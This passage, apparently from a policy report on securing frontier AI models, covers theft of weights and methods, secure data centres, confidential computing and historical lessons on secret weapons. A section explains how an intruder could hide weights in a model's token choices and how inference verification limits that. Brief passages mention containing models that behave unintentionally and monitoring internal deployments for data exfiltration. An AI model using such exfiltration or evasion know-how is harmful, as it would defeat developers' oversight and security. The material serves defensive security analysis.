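The company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, to keep AI from starting to improve itself faster than people can oversee, not to prevent theft. The AI Futures Project estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay it by about two months.

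A long wait meant to slow research could also lead developers to sell a model sooner, unless release has to wait too. The commercial reason to keep a model in-house is largely that it speeds up the company's own research. If a developer expects a six-month lead, a 14-day wait takes up about 8 percent of the time in which its researchers could benefit, and a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up a third to a half. A developer that cannot yet use its model for research has less to lose by selling access.

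### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different safeguards for each stage. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI trains its frontier models on systems cut off from the internet, and a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI designed these measures mainly to contain a model that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. They could also hinder theft, since an intruder can't easily send terabytes of weights out of a network with no route to the internet, although the control system couldn't stop a copy that had already been stolen.

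OpenAI's employees then begin using the model in their ordinary work. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. It monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage, watching especially for attempts to move data out of the company or send confidential information to an unauthorised destination.

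Giving staff access to a model may matter more for protecting OpenAI's methods than later releasing it to the public, because employees give the model access to OpenAI's source code, which customers do not normally do. Testing on staff first is a sensible precaution against misuse, since the company knows who they are and can monitor them. But it also means that the model handles the company's most valuable documents before the public has tried it.

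After releasing a model publicly, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which helps them catch a distiller who spreads requests across accounts. But by the time they do, the distiller already has some of the model's answers.

### Keeping a model's findings secret

Developers sometimes withhold a model's discoveries as well as the model itself. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and asked for its advice on how much to make public and how soon.

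Anthropic and OpenAI are limiting who can see their findings about encryption flaws and keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). These are methods for attacking ciphers, not for building AI models. The secrecy is meant to prevent misuse, but it depends on preventing theft, because anyone who stole the findings could try to use them without a frontier model.

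The public already knows that the weaknesses exist, and by Wiener's argument that alone helps others find them. The companies did not name an affected algorithm, but they confirmed that the new post-quantum cryptography standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. That gives other researchers some idea of where to look, but the companies could hardly have withheld it, because people need to know which systems are safe to switch to.

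The secret is unlikely to last long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Still, withholding the details is useful if it gives defenders time to change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

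Outsiders without the details find it hard to judge how urgent the move is. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA on its own called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief notes that the news agency Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments.

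### Duties to prevent theft

The EU's AI Act requires some protection against theft, because it obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories must decide which attackers their security should stop, and they must consider insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers they expect.

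The Code treats theft mainly as a route to wider harm. A signatory must reduce the public danger from stolen weights to an acceptable level, but it does not have to protect its own commercial lead. This leaves a gap in the protection of methods, because a stolen training technique may help a rival for years without creating a danger that anyone can trace to a particular model.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. They must also report a theft of weights to the state if it results in death or injury. A secret theft by a foreign government might therefore never have to be reported under this provision, even though such a thief could cause the greatest harm later.

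Legal duties and company policies can apply to different models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models covered by the EU's law, and it depends on legal thresholds for training computation. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no such threshold and applies stronger protection when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Capability is the better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen model, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach the same performance. But capability is harder to measure than computation, which is easy to count, because the developer has to run good tests.

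Companies have also set their own security standards:

- Anthropic applied a stricter standard, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It introduced more than 100 security controls, including caps on data leaving the systems that hold the weights. The standard did not cover the most capable state attackers. A revision that month also excluded sophisticated insiders.
- Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 matched dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were recommendations, and Google argued that their value depended partly on other developers taking similar measures.
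- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required security controls before a model reached the public if it had "High" capability, and during development if it had "Critical" capability. Astra is therefore a test of how the company protects a model before release.

Anthropic's standard does not claim to protect against some of the thieves most likely to succeed. Linwei Ding took Google's files without breaking in, and RAND reserves its highest security level for attacks by the most capable states. Stating these exclusions openly does not assure the public that the best-equipped thieves will fail.

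Outside checks are another weakness. Deutscher reports that Amodei proposes having auditors attack developers' systems in simulations to test how well they protect weights from theft. Amodei also wants the law to require outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. Lifland's group supports both proposals. An evaluator inside the company could check whether a control works as described, which a published framework cannot show. But each evaluator is one more person with inside knowledge, so the developer has to limit what they can copy while still letting them look.

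### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers publish their weights. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the licence allowed anyone to use, modify and distill the model and to sell products based on it. A developer that publishes a model gives up control over where it runs, who uses it and which version they use. The developer can still choose when to publish and keep its training methods secret.

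Publishing weights removes the danger of theft but makes misuse harder to prevent. The owner of a hosted model can withdraw it, as Anthropic has shown. *Claude Fable 5.2* includes an announcement that access to Fable 5 "has been restored". DeepSeek could stop running R1 on its own servers, but it couldn't stop others from running the published weights on theirs.

Developers can test for the worst misuse before they publish a model's weights. Before releasing two open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of the larger one to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI judged that even this version did not reach its "High" level of capability. The test made sense because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same and remove the safeguards, but it could not cover training techniques invented later.

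Open releases also affect how long other developers have to guard their models. The EU's Code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. By Raschka's measure of how far open-weight models lag, the commitment might cover a model for only about three months, or longer if the model is strong in cybersecurity, where the gap is wider. Once the exemption applied, the developer could stop guarding the old weights, but it would probably have a newer model to protect on the same servers.

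## Can a model run in an exposed place without being stolen?

A developer has less reason to keep a model out of risky places if the equipment there can protect the weights. Encryption and specialised hardware can already protect them fairly well against remote hackers and curious technicians, but these defences are weakest against an adversary who owns the building and can take the machine apart.

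More model weights are likely to end up in exposed places. Since July 2025, US policy has promoted exporting American AI technology, from chips to models, to allied countries. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 warns that local employees, data centre operators or governments there could threaten the weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues for settling which models and tasks can go to which countries, and on what conditions, before today's investments become too costly to reverse.

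### A data centre with one-way links

The most ambitious proposal is to protect the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for a data centre that only runs trained models. The design is intended to meet SL5, the security level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

Engineers would divide the computers into partitions and use data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so even an intruder who controls all the software can't send anything back along it. For the most critical components, they would use formal methods, which means stating exactly what a component may do, then proving mathematically that its design never does anything else. If they forget to rule something out, such as leaking a secret through the timing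 of messages, the proof doesn't cover it. Proofs are much easier for simple components, which is one reason to leave out any feature the building doesn't need.

A patent application, *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture* (2024), describes a general arrangement of two diodes that could be used to query a model inside a protected zone. An ordinary computer outside the zone would receive the user's question and send it in through the first diode. The model would send its answer out through the second diode to the same computer, which would deliver it to the user. An intruder who slipped malicious code in with a question would get nothing back through the first diode, not even confirmation that the code had arrived. To steal anything, the intruder would have to get it out through the second diode, disguised as an answer. The diodes can't prevent this, because they control the direction of the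 data and not its content.

Such a building would be awkward to use. Comer and Young (2026) did a similar exercise in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, listing the steps involved in running a model and removing every one they could. They ended up with a data centre that answers intermittently and with delays. It runs fixed software on custom equipment, has no networking, restricts what anyone can bring in and keeps few people on site. They thought the usual approach, adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre, had "limited upside".

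RAND accepts many of the same constraints and therefore recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. A model with so little connectivity would struggle to search the web or work in a customer's own systems, which is much of what people now want from AI agents. Fixed software could also delay upgrades to newer models, so the installed one might soon be out of date. An intelligence agency that wants to analyse its own files may accept these limits, because it already keeps those files on isolated computers. Emergency services can rarely wait long for an answer, so they would need a version with less delay than Comer and Young's.

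RAND says the technologies are proven and such data centres can be built today. It also urges governments and companies to start detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that the cost and capacity of a finished one are still uncertain. The rules for judging whether a building has reached SL5 are also at an early stage. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart (2026) published version 0.1 of a proposed standard in May. It has ten families of controls, and Thiergart noted gaps that may eventually require government involvement.

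### Weights that only an approved chip can read

Most customers will never have a building like that, so engineers have tried to protect the weights inside ordinary servers. Encryption protects them in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. At that point, the company that supplies a rented server can normally read anything in its memory, according to *Security Model*, the AI company Cohere's guide to its hosting service.

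Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. The developer first sends the encrypted weights. The chip then computes a short fingerprint of the software running in the protected area and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved, a procedure called attestation. If both are correct, the developer sends the decryption key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

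This could let a developer place a model in a customer's own data centre. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has published a reference design for this setup, in which the customer controls which data goes in and where the answers go, while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. Because NVIDIA sells the chips, its description is best read as what the system should do when everything works.

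Attestation shows which software is running but not whether it is free of flaws. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda that draws on more than 20 experts, says that even the most advanced of these systems depend on dozens of components. A flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The hardware also has to be genuine. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the centres from buying components from China.

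In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for deciding when a machine may have the key to a model's weights. OPAQUE's chief platform officer said that existing services protect the customer from the model, whereas this one "protects the model from the customer". The developer signs a list of conditions for releasing the key. To get it, a machine must request a single-use challenge from a key broker and include the challenge in its signed proof, which prevents it from reusing an old proof. The developer can withdraw access later, but this would not recover weights that somebody had already extracted.

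Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs in a single ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests cover the standard's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor, the chip that does most of a model's calculations.

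### When the adversary holds the machine

Even on real hardware, a valid signature doesn't prove that the chip made it, because an attacker who has extracted the chip's secret key can produce the same signature. He could then write a program that imitates an approved chip, pass the broker's checks, get the decryption key and unlock the weights on his own computer.

Pogorelec calls physical attacks on these chips "real and documented", and OPAQUE refers its users to the research rather than claiming to have solved the problem. Someone who holds the machine can open it, attach instruments to its circuits, and measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs. They can also ruin several machines before succeeding with one. A remote hacker can do almost none of this, and a dishonest technician in a guarded data centre may get only a few minutes alone with a server. Gekker and colleagues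 conclude that trusted execution environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

Armies packed destruct charges with their cipher machines, which a frightened person had to set off when the enemy arrived. Encryption doesn't depend on anyone acting in time, but it leaves the enemy with an intact device and unlimited time to work on it. A developer could reasonably use confidential computing to let a trusted bank host a model. That protection would not be a good reason to send the weights to a company whose government might seize the machines and hand them to a laboratory.

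Approving several kinds of chip increases the risk of theft. In October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to supplement its NVIDIA chips. As elsiejang1 points out, each kind has its own security architecture. If a developer sends the same weights to all of them, an attacker can choose the one that is easiest to break.

Gekker and colleagues describe a proposed device, the secure weight module, that would be harder to attack because it could do almost nothing except run a model. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. The weights would sit in write-once memory, separate from the memory for questions and answers, and fixed pathways between the two would keep weight data from crossing over. If the case detected an attempt to open it, it would erase what was inside. The agenda suggests that these protections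 should slow the model by less than 10 percent.

The module is probably several years from production. Devices that guard cryptographic keys already work similarly, but their chips are much simpler than those a large model needs. Leading firms estimate that hardware that can resist tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief may be able to steal a model's weights without physical access to the machine. An intruder who controls the server's software could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for example in its choice of synonyms or punctuation. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and reassemble the pieces. Caps on outgoing data only slow this down. A developer can also require every outgoing message to match an incoming request, so that the server cannot send anything unprompted.

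*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a model's answers for hidden data. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives each possible token a probability and then uses a random number to choose one. The random numbers are calculated from a starting number called the seed, so another computer with the same model, question and seed can repeat each choice and should almost always get the same token. If an intruder changes tokens to carry hidden data, some of the new tokens will be ones the model would almost never have chosen.

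The match isn't perfect, because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals, which occasionally changes a token. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers continued in only one way at about 95 percent of points and in two ways at about 5 percent. When they ran a smaller model on their own equipment, 99.8 percent of points had a single continuation. Much of the variation therefore comes from how a busy service runs its computers, and a developer that reduces it leaves a thief less room to hide data.

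In their scheme, the gateway between the servers and the customers logs every question, answer and seed. A separate, isolated computer recomputes a random sample of the answers and flags unlikely tokens for the security team. Checking an answer takes roughly a third to a fifth of the computing time needed to write it, because the answer already exists and the computer can check all the tokens in one pass.

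The check limits how much data a thief can hide. If Aₜ tokens would pass the check at position t, the thief's choice among them can carry at most log₂ Aₜ bits, so a whole answer can carry at most

log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … + log₂ Aₙ bits.

A thief can send no data through a position where the check accepts only one token, and can send one bit where it accepts two. Without a check, the thief could choose any token in the model's vocabulary and send about 16 bits per token.

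Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, using 500 questions and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest, Qwen3-30B, the check cut the amount of data a thief could leak by more than 99.5 percent. A service that sends out a terabyte a day could leak a one-terabyte model in about a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it. By then open-weight models would probably have caught up with the stolen one.

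The factor of 200 assumes that, without the check, the thief could send any tokens he liked. The result would be gibberish, which simpler filters can catch. A thief who keeps the text readable sends much less data to begin with, so the check slows him by a smaller factor. He would still need more than 200 days, unless he found questions that make the model less predictable, a possibility that Rinberg and colleagues leave open. They also treat the weights as incompressible. If a thief could compress them fourfold, 200 days would become 50.

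The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. The paper reports in one place that the check wrongly flags below 1 percent of honest tokens, and in another that it flags 0.01 percent. For answers of 500 tokens, the first rate would mean up to five false alarms per answer, and the second would mean one in every twenty answers. At the higher rate, a security team couldn't investigate each alarm and would have to add up the evidence for each customer or machine.

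The checking computer needs to check only a small part of the traffic. If one answer in a hundred carries hidden data, checking about 460 random answers gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the intruder can't predict which answers the computer will check. Recognising the theft may require many such answers, and checking 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least a hundred of them. Unless the developer holds answers back until they pass, some of the data will have left before the theft is detected.

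The scheme assumes that the checking computer can be trusted, the log is complete and the thief has no other way to get data out. Otherwise, a thief could leak data through the timing of answers or carry away a disk. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that devices monitoring AI chips under an international agreement would similarly have to intercept all or nearly all of the chips' communications to be effective. Inference verification therefore suits a data centre where the developer controls the exits, even if an intruder controls the servers. It offers almost no protection in a building that the adversary runs. It would work well with RAND's diodes, since every answer would have to leave through a known link.

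### What exists and what is still research

Gekker and colleagues had 14 workshop participants from industry, government and civil society score possible priorities for their AI security agenda, published in July 2026. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither was in the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also took into account how difficult each priority would be and how much others were already doing about it.

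Chipmakers and large cloud companies already sell confidential computing. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers. But there is no common standard for attestation across different chips, and the agenda describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. If something goes wrong inside a protected area, the developer's own security team may not be able to inspect its contents to find out what happened.

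RAND's claim that a secure data centre can be built today is compatible with the agenda's view that a secure weight module is years away. A data centre can use walls, guards and a small staff to keep attackers away from the chips, whereas the module would have to resist attackers who physically hold it. For the next few years, a developer can therefore protect a model better by choosing a well-guarded building than by relying on the chip. Hardware protection may still reduce the number of people the developer has to trust in that building.

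Claims of protection against the most capable states are also hard to test. According to the agenda, no company hired to attack a system can fully imitate such a state. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells this kind of testing and could profit from the recommendation to develop it further. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The point is still plausible, since a private company can't legally do much of what an intelligence service does.

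### Copies made without the weights

Even if a model's weights were perfectly secure, rivals could still distill the model from its answers. Distillers use ordinary customer access, so guarding the weights doesn't stop them. Inference verification doesn't catch them either, because the answers they collect are exactly what the model should have written.

Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem even for the secure weight module. They suggest watching for suspicious patterns of questions and limiting how much each answer reveals, for example by adding a little noise or withholding the model's reasoning and the probabilities it gave to other words. Some of these measures would make the service worse for honest customers, who may want to read the reasoning to check an answer. Cryptographers spent decades proving that a device can use a secret key without revealing it. Nobody has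 done the equivalent for a model, and it may not be possible, because customers pay for the same abilities that a distiller wants to copy.

These measures do even less to protect methods. Confidential computing has so far focused on running finished models. Gekker and colleagues want to extend it to training, where the data, the designs and the unfinished models are just as sensitive. But the researchers who develop a method have to understand it, so they could still reveal it from memory.

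The agenda instead proposes government-supported background checks and monitoring for staff with access to sensitive systems, which ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for most of a year, and better monitoring might have caught him sooner. But it would not stop an honest engineer from changing jobs and remembering what worked.

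## What goes wrong when few people may use or test a thing?

If a device is kept from most of its future users, they can't discover its faults. The US Navy entered the Second World War with a secret torpedo exploder, the Mark 6, that hardly any of its submarine crews had ever fired. The Navy then needed 22 months of war to make the exploder reliable.

An ordinary torpedo blew a hole in a ship's side, where the newest warships had the most protection. The Navy wanted the Mark 6 to set off the charge a few feet beneath the keel, where one explosion could break a ship in two. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field around it. As the torpedo passed under the hull, the change in the field produced a voltage in a coil and tripped a thyratron, the same kind of switch used in the proximity fuze.

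### Two shots in 1926

Engineers at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island, started the project in 1922 and tried the exploder on an old submarine in May 1926. Frank Blazich, a Smithsonian curator writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that the first torpedo passed under the target without exploding and the second broke it in two. But according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, the first shot sank the submarine. Before the war, the Navy never again fired the exploder at a target it was willing to destroy.

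If Blazich is right, the results were almost useless as a measure of reliability. An exploder that worked one time in five and one that worked four times in five would each have a 32 percent chance of exactly one success in two shots.

The Bureau feared that rivals would develop countermeasures or redesign their hulls, so it did not tell the fleet that the Mark 6 existed. Ships received the Mark 5, a lookalike without the magnetic feature. Even the people working on the Mark 6 had only a vague idea of what it was. In 1939 Newport reported that some exploders were going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau that the engineers were not testing the device properly. The corrections the Bureau then ordered were not enough.

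In the summer of 1941 the Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, decided that the fleet's familiarity with the exploder mattered more than keeping it secret. Newport began training selected officers and issued a limited number of exploders. By then crews had too little time to test them before the war.

### Three faults, one behind another

The Mark 14, the main American submarine torpedo, ran about 10 feet deeper than its crews set it, but the Bureau did not accept this until August 1942. Many torpedoes had passed too far beneath their targets for the exploder to react. Once crews corrected for the depth error, some torpedoes began exploding as much as 50 feet before reaching the target. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 percent of their shots, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 percent. Neither side had a reliable count, because an early explosion could look like a hit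 through a periscope.

F. J. Milford's history of American torpedoes for the Naval Submarine League explains one cause. The exploder reacted to changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. At Newport the Earth's field slopes steeply, and a ship there changes the horizontal part most sharply almost directly under its keel. Nearer the equator, where American submarines did much of their fighting, the field is closer to horizontal, and the exploder worked less well. Most of the tests had taken place at magnetic latitudes similar to Newport's, so hundreds more shots there might not have revealed the problem.

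On 9 April 1943 the submarine USS Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, writes that seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, and that they only lightly damaged one carrier. Nearly all the captains who suspected the torpedoes' exploder asked permission to switch off its magnetic feature, and the Navy refused. The captain of USS Sargo had done it anyway on his first patrol, in December 1941, and got into considerable trouble. Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his Pacific submarines to disable it in June 1943.

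Once the torpedoes stopped exploding too early, crews found that those that struck a ship squarely often failed to explode. The Mark 14 ran at 46 knots, compared with 33.5 for older torpedoes, and the extra speed nearly doubled the force of impact, which bent the firing pin's guides. Submariners confirmed this by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii. Lighter parts solved the problem by October.

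In 1942, according to Defense Media Network, American submarine crews in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes and claimed 211 sinkings, but Japanese records examined after the war confirmed only 109, about one for every 13 torpedoes fired. The exploder's share of the failures is unknown, because crews also missed for ordinary reasons and many torpedoes ran too deep.

### Was secrecy to blame?

Cox, who directed the Navy's history command, blames money instead. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy could not afford to destroy many in tests. The depth fault had nothing to do with the secret, since a torpedo that had been in service for 25 years also ran deep. Newport missed the error partly because its depth recorder, like the torpedo's own depth control, measured water pressure at a misleading point on the hull. The German navy's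 torpedoes had almost the same faults, and it court-martialled four senior officers over them.

Lack of money is a weaker excuse for missing the magnetic fault. In peacetime exercises, crews already set their torpedoes to run under the target ship to avoid damaging either the ship or the torpedo. *Torpedoes* points out that these shots could have tested the Mark 6 many times over, if the fleet had been allowed to have it. The tests would not have required sinking a ship, and some would have taken place far from Newport.

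Secrecy may even have made the exploder more complicated. When the thyratron switched on, it powered an electromagnet that moved a lever, which tripped the mechanism for exploding on contact. Milford presumes the designers chose this arrangement so that they could leave out the magnetic part and issue the rest as the Mark 5. Later versions sent the current straight to the detonator, a change that The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* credits with removing a possible source of failure.

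By the autumn of 1943 the Bureau had improved versions ready, but submariners no longer trusted them. According to the Bureau's history, the fleet held no further trials of the magnetic feature after April 1944. *A New Perspective* disputes that this was the end of the magnetic exploder, because manuals from late in the war describe better ones, though the manuals are poor evidence that anyone fired these exploders in combat.

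The secrecy protected very little. Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders before the war. Japan lacked one only because its navy thought them impractical, and it may have known enough about the Mark 6 to take countermeasures.

### A gun that its own army barely knew

A secret weapon can also work as designed but disappoint because its users don't know what to do with it. This is the traditional explanation for the poor results of the mitrailleuse, which France used against Prussia in 1870. The main French model was an early machine gun with 25 clustered barrels, which a gunner fired one after another by turning a crank.

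The French had kept the gun top secret and expected it to change warfare. Their commanders treated it as artillery and fired it at long range, where it was inaccurate, weak and outclassed by Prussia's Krupp cannon. Forgotten Weapons, a website on historical firearms, accepts that the gun was secret but attributes the mistake to a worldwide lack of experience with such weapons.

Both explanations may be partly right. Trials with ordinary regiments would have given the French some of the experience that everyone lacked. But the gun sat on a wheeled carriage like a cannon and had a crew of artillerymen, so an army that knew it well might have made the same mistake. Secrecy is a plausible reason for the gun's misuse, but it doesn't explain the French defeat well, because better training would not have improved France's cannon.

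### Secret programmes that tested well

Other weapons developers kept their work secret and still tested it thoroughly. The makers of the proximity fuze, which was at least as secret as the Mark 6, shot down target planes with it before it went into combat. The Japanese navy spent more than a decade developing its Type 93 torpedo, which ran on compressed oxygen and had a much longer range than American torpedoes. Most sailors on the ships that carried it did not know what was in its oxygen tank. Yet the navy fired it repeatedly at real target ships, and it was reliable from the start of the war.

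In 1940, an informant told the American naval attaché in Tokyo about Japan's Type 93 torpedo. The Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report, partly because it did not believe Japan could have a better torpedo than its own. The Bureau was wrong about both navies' torpedoes, and testing its own more realistically would at least have shaken its confidence.

The American B-2 stealth bomber was another secret that was put to a serious test. In *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, Collier (2026) describes a 1981 exercise in which a team playing the enemy set new Soviet-style air defences against the design. Its planners had meant the bomber to fly high, but the exercise convinced them that it must also be able to fly low. Gusts could make it unstable at low altitude, so engineers changed the shape of the wing.

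Secrecy did more to weaken outside control of the B-2's cost than to weaken testing of its design, since the engineers had a team trying to defeat it. For years only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes, so most of the politicians who funded the bomber could not examine its cost. The Air Force eventually bought 20 bombers for $44.7 billion, more than $2 billion each. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built an earlier stealth aircraft, warned against using secrecy "to cover up mistakes".

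These programmes differed from the Mark 6 mainly in how hard people tried to make the device fail. A few well-chosen testers with a realistic target can find faults that many casual users would miss. In the late 1930s, American radar researchers instead brought in more expertise by disclosing their work in full to the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories, without making it public.

### What testers inside an AI company can miss

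A developer can test an AI model far more cheaply than a navy can test a torpedo, because a failed test destroys nothing. But people use a model for many more purposes than a torpedo. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, a thousand test conversations have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and 50,000 have a 99 percent chance.

More conversations won't help if none of the testers does the kind of work that triggers the fault, just as more shots at Newport wouldn't have revealed how the exploder behaved near the equator. If one organisation in twenty does that kind of work, a group of five partners has a 23 percent chance of including one, compared with 92 percent for a group of fifty. So a developer that limits access can learn more by choosing partners in different fields than by choosing similar ones.

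Partners can do most of this testing without having the weights. If a developer serves fifty partners from its own data centre, it gains fifty groups of testers without creating more copies of the model to steal. Each partner still adds logins that could be misused and answers that a rival could collect. But the developer loses much less outside testing by refusing to install copies elsewhere than by refusing customers.

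Professional evaluators may need more access than ordinary customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, evaluators need more access to find jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to provide "appropriate access" without defining it. Some security researchers have complained that they don't know what kind of access a company has given them. If they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is sound or their access was too narrow.

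### Defenders who have to wait

A model that can find software flaws is useful to attackers and to the people who fix the flaws. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to chosen organisations in April 2026, those organisations could start repairing their systems before most attackers had anything comparable, but everyone else had to wait.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thought the group should have included CISA, the US agency for protecting civilian computer networks. In an article on the website of Encode AI, an advocacy group, she suggests that the agency could have used early access to coordinate defences among companies that run critical infrastructure. This would have added one user and might have helped many organisations that had no access. Including the agency also adds little security risk if it only sends questions to a model on the developer's servers.

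The wait matters because a lead in cybersecurity is short. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months. If they took that long to match Mythos Preview, defenders who waited about two months for the public release of Fable 5 had only another two to five months before attackers could download a similar model. Many of those defenders also had less capable AI help than the chosen partners, because Fable 5 passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a weaker model.

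The number of flaws that early partners find only partly measures what the restriction achieves, because they might have found some of those flaws with older tools, and a larger group might have found others. A better measure would compare how many important systems were repaired before attackers could find their flaws with how many would have been under a wider release.

### Lost sales and worried allies

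A US government order showed how disruptive a restriction can be. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the commerce secretary ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The stated reasons were national security and a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from the rest, so it suspended access for all customers.

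The suspension lasted twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Raschka measured the company's general lead over open-weight models that December at about 93 days, so the suspension took up more than a fifth of the time in which a new model is worth most. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no amounts, and as chief executive he has an obvious interest in making this claim.

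Allies have reason to remember the episode for longer. RUSI argues that it showed them that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. Ten days before the order, the White House had also arranged for the US government to preview certain models before any other partner. The arrangement is voluntary, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified, so other governments cannot see it.

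RUSI expects such measures to push other countries towards their own models or towards open-weight ones. A group of British companies including BAE Systems is planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed new support for European AI. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Chinese developers could therefore gain customers because of a restriction meant to keep China from getting American AI.

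Some of these projects began before the June order. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and governments have also wanted their own AI for reasons of language and industry. Building a frontier model is so expensive that many countries will probably keep buying American ones. Still, General Dynamics and Northrop found no buyers for fighters that were second best, and AI customers, unlike those air forces, have a free alternative.

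RUSI accepts that developers may have good reasons to limit access by vetting users and controlling where they work. It mainly objects that companies and governments set the limits case by case, without published criteria or a way to appeal. Evaluators and defenders could then be denied access because they lack the right contacts, even when including them would add almost no risk of theft.

### A model that only the staff can use

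A model can still be in use when the public has no access to it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argued in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must also cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". Customers cannot report faults in a model they have never seen, and journalists and independent researchers may not know that it exists.

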